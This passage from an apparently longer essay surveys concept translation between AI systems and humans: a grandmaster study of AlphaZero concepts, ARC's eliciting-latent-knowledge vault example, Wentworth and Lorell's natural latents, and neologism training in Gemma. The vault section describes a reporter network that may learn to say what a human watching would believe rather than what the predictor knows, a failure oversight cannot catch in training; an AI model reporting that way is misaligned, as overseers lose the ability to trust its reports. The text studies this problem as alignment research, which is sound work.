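| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, but whole-number changes that follow this pattern cannot have a standard error much below 0.3. The average gain is therefore at most about three standard errors from zero, which is decent but not overwhelming evidence of improvement.

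The cause of the improvement is less clear. The researchers acknowledge that studying AlphaZero's play may have prompted the grandmasters to look for counterintuitive moves in general, though they think players at this level do so anyway. The grandmasters had no control group, unlike the student networks, which were compared with networks trained on random positions. A second group of players who studied AlphaZero's lines from unrelated positions would show how much of the gain came from the particular concepts.

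The 2023 version of *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* also describes a failure. One concept involved playing for space despite having lost material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before studying the concept, but rejected its move in a later puzzle. Other grandmasters mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose a different one.

These concepts may also have human equivalents. In one puzzle, AlphaZero puts a bishop where a pawn can chase it away, then retreats it to the square the grandmaster would have chosen in the first place. The pawn's advance weakens the black king, which allows a queen sacrifice several moves later. Players already know how to provoke a weakness and how to sacrifice a queen, so only the combination seems new. Schut and colleagues concede that it is not immediately clear what the puzzles for this concept have in common. Their study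 shows that people may be able to learn from an agent's concepts without having names for them. But because the concepts concern plans, not kinds of object, the study does not show where such a concept would go in a class hierarchy.

### The diamond in the vault

The Alignment Research Center's 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge gives a practical example of the translation problem. A computer-controlled vault protects a diamond. One network, the predictor, takes a plan for operating the vault and predicts what the cameras will show. Some plans would let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. The predictor's activations might contain the fact that the diamond is gone, even though the predicted video still appears to show it. People therefore train a second network, the reporter, to read those activations and answer the question "Is the diamond in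 the vault?"

People can label only the cases they can check. In those cases, a reporter that translates what the predictor represents gives the same answers as one that works out what a person watching the video would believe. "The diamond is there" and "the diamond seems to be there" coincide in training, as the coin and the end of the level did in CoinRun. The CoinRun researchers could separate those two by moving the coin, but the cases that would separate the two reporters are exactly the ones people would label wrongly.

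If the predictor models the vault as a collection of atoms, there may be no single part of its activations that corresponds to "diamond". Someone then has to find the combination that does, a task known as ontology identification, and decide what should count as a diamond. Diamond dust on the vault floor, for instance, contains all the diamond's atoms but is probably not what the owner wanted.

One response to the report argued that no automatic method could do this reliably from easy examples alone. In outline:

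1. The question has a correct answer, yes or no, in every case under consideration.
2. There is an easy set of cases that people can recognise and answer perfectly.
3. The method is safe. A reporter that it trains on the easy set never answers yes when the correct answer is no.
4. The method generalises. If a simple reading of the predictor's activations can safely answer yes in some case outside the easy set, the method finds a reporter that does so.
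5. People can trust that new yes, add the case to the easy set and train again. They can always find a predictor that makes another such step possible.
6. The process can therefore stop only when no case with the answer yes is left outside the set, and the reporters together then answer every case correctly.
7. In some very unfamiliar cases, the correct answer depends on what people value.
8. The easy examples contained no information about what people value, so it is a mystery how the method could have obtained it.

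The argument's proponents did not claim to have proved it. They had not shown that the process would end, since it might keep adding cases forever without covering them all, and they described the last two steps as informal.

They supported the seventh step with the example of a robot surgeon that rebuilds a pet dog as its own mirror image, down to the molecules. The dog seems healthy and every organ works, but it starves because it can no longer digest any food on Earth. A diamond treated the same way would be as good as before. Whether a mirror image still counts as the same healthy dog, or the same diamond, seems to depend on what the owner wants from each.

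Readers objected to several steps. The most serious objection is to the first, which limits the argument to cases with a clear answer. If the cases stay that clear, the seventh step has nothing to apply to. If they include disputes over the meaning of "diamond" or "healthy", there was never much reason to accept the fifth step, which says that people can always find a suitable predictor. Another reader pointed out that the hard part is settling how our concepts extend, and that assuming a correct answer to every case assumes someone has already done this.

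A third objection was that a reporter could decline to judge the difficult cases. For example, it could accept whatever follows logically from the examples and answer "ambiguous" to the rest. A planner could then choose only plans for which the answer is a clear yes. The reply was that knowing where to stop also requires knowing what people value, because someone who had never heard of mirror-image molecules would see nothing ambiguous about the dog. This reply is somewhat convincing for a reporter that is meant to go far beyond its examples, but much less so for one that goes only slightly beyond them.

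Given these objections, the argument falls well short of an impossibility result, but it does identify a limit to what a reporter could learn about "food" from examples of food. Suppose the designer adds an agent that can digest wood. Whether logs are now food depends on whether she wants the word to mean what nourishes the first agent or what nourishes any agent, and she cannot settle that by labelling more apples and stones.

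### Natural latents

John Wentworth and David Lorell approach translation from the other side, asking when it must succeed. In *Natural Latents* (2025), they consider two agents that make the same predictions about what they observe but explain their observations by different hidden variables, or latents. For two observations X₁ and X₂, a latent Λ is natural in the exact sense if it meets two conditions:

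- **Mediation.** Once Λ is known, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so neither gives any further information about the other.
- **Redundancy.** Either observation alone reveals Λ, which means that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

If one agent's latent is natural, it is a function of any latent that satisfies mediation in the other agent's model. In the exact case, X₁ and X₂ are independent given the second agent's latent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. But f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) both always equal the first agent's latent, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it doesn't vary. Each value of the second agent's latent therefore goes with exactly one value of the first agent's.

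Suppose the designer of the foraging game always places objects in pairs of the same kind, whose sizes and bruises vary independently. We can then learn an object's kind by looking at its partner, but once we know the kind, the partner gives us no further information about the object. The kind is therefore a natural latent. If an agent's latent fully accounts for the resemblance within pairs, it must encode, in some form, whether a pair is apples, pears, stones or logs.

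"Food or not" satisfies redundancy, because either object reveals it, but not mediation, because it does not explain why apples come with apples and not with pears. The proof only requires the first agent's latent to satisfy redundancy, so "food" can still be translated into the terms of any agent whose latent mediates. But if an agent has merged apples and pears, its latent does not mediate, and no translation can recover "apple" from it.

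Exact natural latents are rare. They exist only if the observations become independent once we know some feature that each of them reveals with certainty. If the soil made both fruits in a pair a little sweeter, but neither fruit revealed exactly how good the soil was, there would be no exact natural latent. *Natural Latents* notes that the interesting cases usually meet the conditions only approximately.

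The theorem is about probability distributions and does not establish that any trained network's concepts meet its conditions. There is some reason to doubt that the concepts of agents trained only on rewards do, because these agents need not predict everything they see. The foraging agent, for example, has no use for the size of the second apple. An agent that learns to generate its future view, as SimCore did, is more likely to have concepts that meet the conditions. A tester could check a concept directly by testing whether she can read it from each object separately, and whether one object still helps the agent predict the other after she accounts for the concept.

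### New words or longer descriptions

If a network's concepts differ from ours, describing them in our words may be misleading. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose coining new words. They observe that a researcher who finds activations that correlate with positive and negative reviews will naturally label them "sentiment" and assume that the network's concept is the same as the human one. A new word would remind her that the two concepts only overlap.

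Their method adds a word to a language model's vocabulary and trains only the vector for that word, using pairs of better and worse responses to prompts that contain it. All the other weights stay fixed, so the model behaves as before when the word is absent. Two of their three experiments taught human concepts to the model Gemma. In one, Gemma never met a required length of several hundred words when asked in ordinary English, but often did when the request contained the new word. In the other, it had to guess a number from 1 to 9. It nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses would include a randomly chosen number only about 20 per cent of the time. A new word for "diverse" made its guesses much more varied.

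The third experiment tried to convey one of the machine's concepts to humans. The researchers had Gemma rate its own responses and trained a word for "good" on the ones it rated highest and lowest. When they used the word to ask for an extremely good response, Gemma rated the results 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when they asked for the opposite. Asked for a tiramisu recipe, Gemma gave an effusive one for "good" and refused to give one for "not good". This reveals something about Gemma's ratings, but we can describe most of it in ordinary English as "enthusiastic and not a refusal".

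The natural reply to the proposal is that existing words are enough if we use more of them. Hewitt and colleagues accept that a description may exist for any concept, but expect some to be long and cumbersome. Without the word "house", they argue, we would have to describe a house every time we mentioned one, and could not form "houseboat" or "courthouse".

The disagreement is partly about two uses of a new word. In an ontology, a new name can abbreviate an expression that the existing terms already allow. For example, a name for the class "region where German and French are both official languages" saves space but doesn't let the ontology express anything new. A new word is indispensable only if no expression in the existing terms picks out the same cases. For most purposes, including every test on the foraging grid, a definition in existing terms may well be enough. AlphaZero's concepts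 are better candidates for new terms, though nobody has shown that they cannot be defined in the old ones.

In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested whether such descriptions are good enough. They asked models to explain their new words, then put each explanation into a prompt in place of the word and measured whether it had the same effect. One model described a word trained on incorrect answers as meaning, in part, "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". The researchers also found what they call machine-only synonyms, words that people see as unrelated but that cause similar behaviour in the model. In such cases, a description can pass the test without helping a human reader understand the new word.

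For the foraging agent, a tester could write Foodₘ for whatever makes the agent's food signal respond and keep Food for the designer's class. Apple ⊑ Foodₘ and Foodₘ ⊑ Food are then separate claims. If the signal responds to all apples but also to round red stones, the first claim is true and the second is false. The tester can describe Foodₘ as "fruit or round red stone" and check that description on objects the agent has never seen. If the description fails on a red log, she can revise it without having to decide whether the agent "really" has the concept of food.
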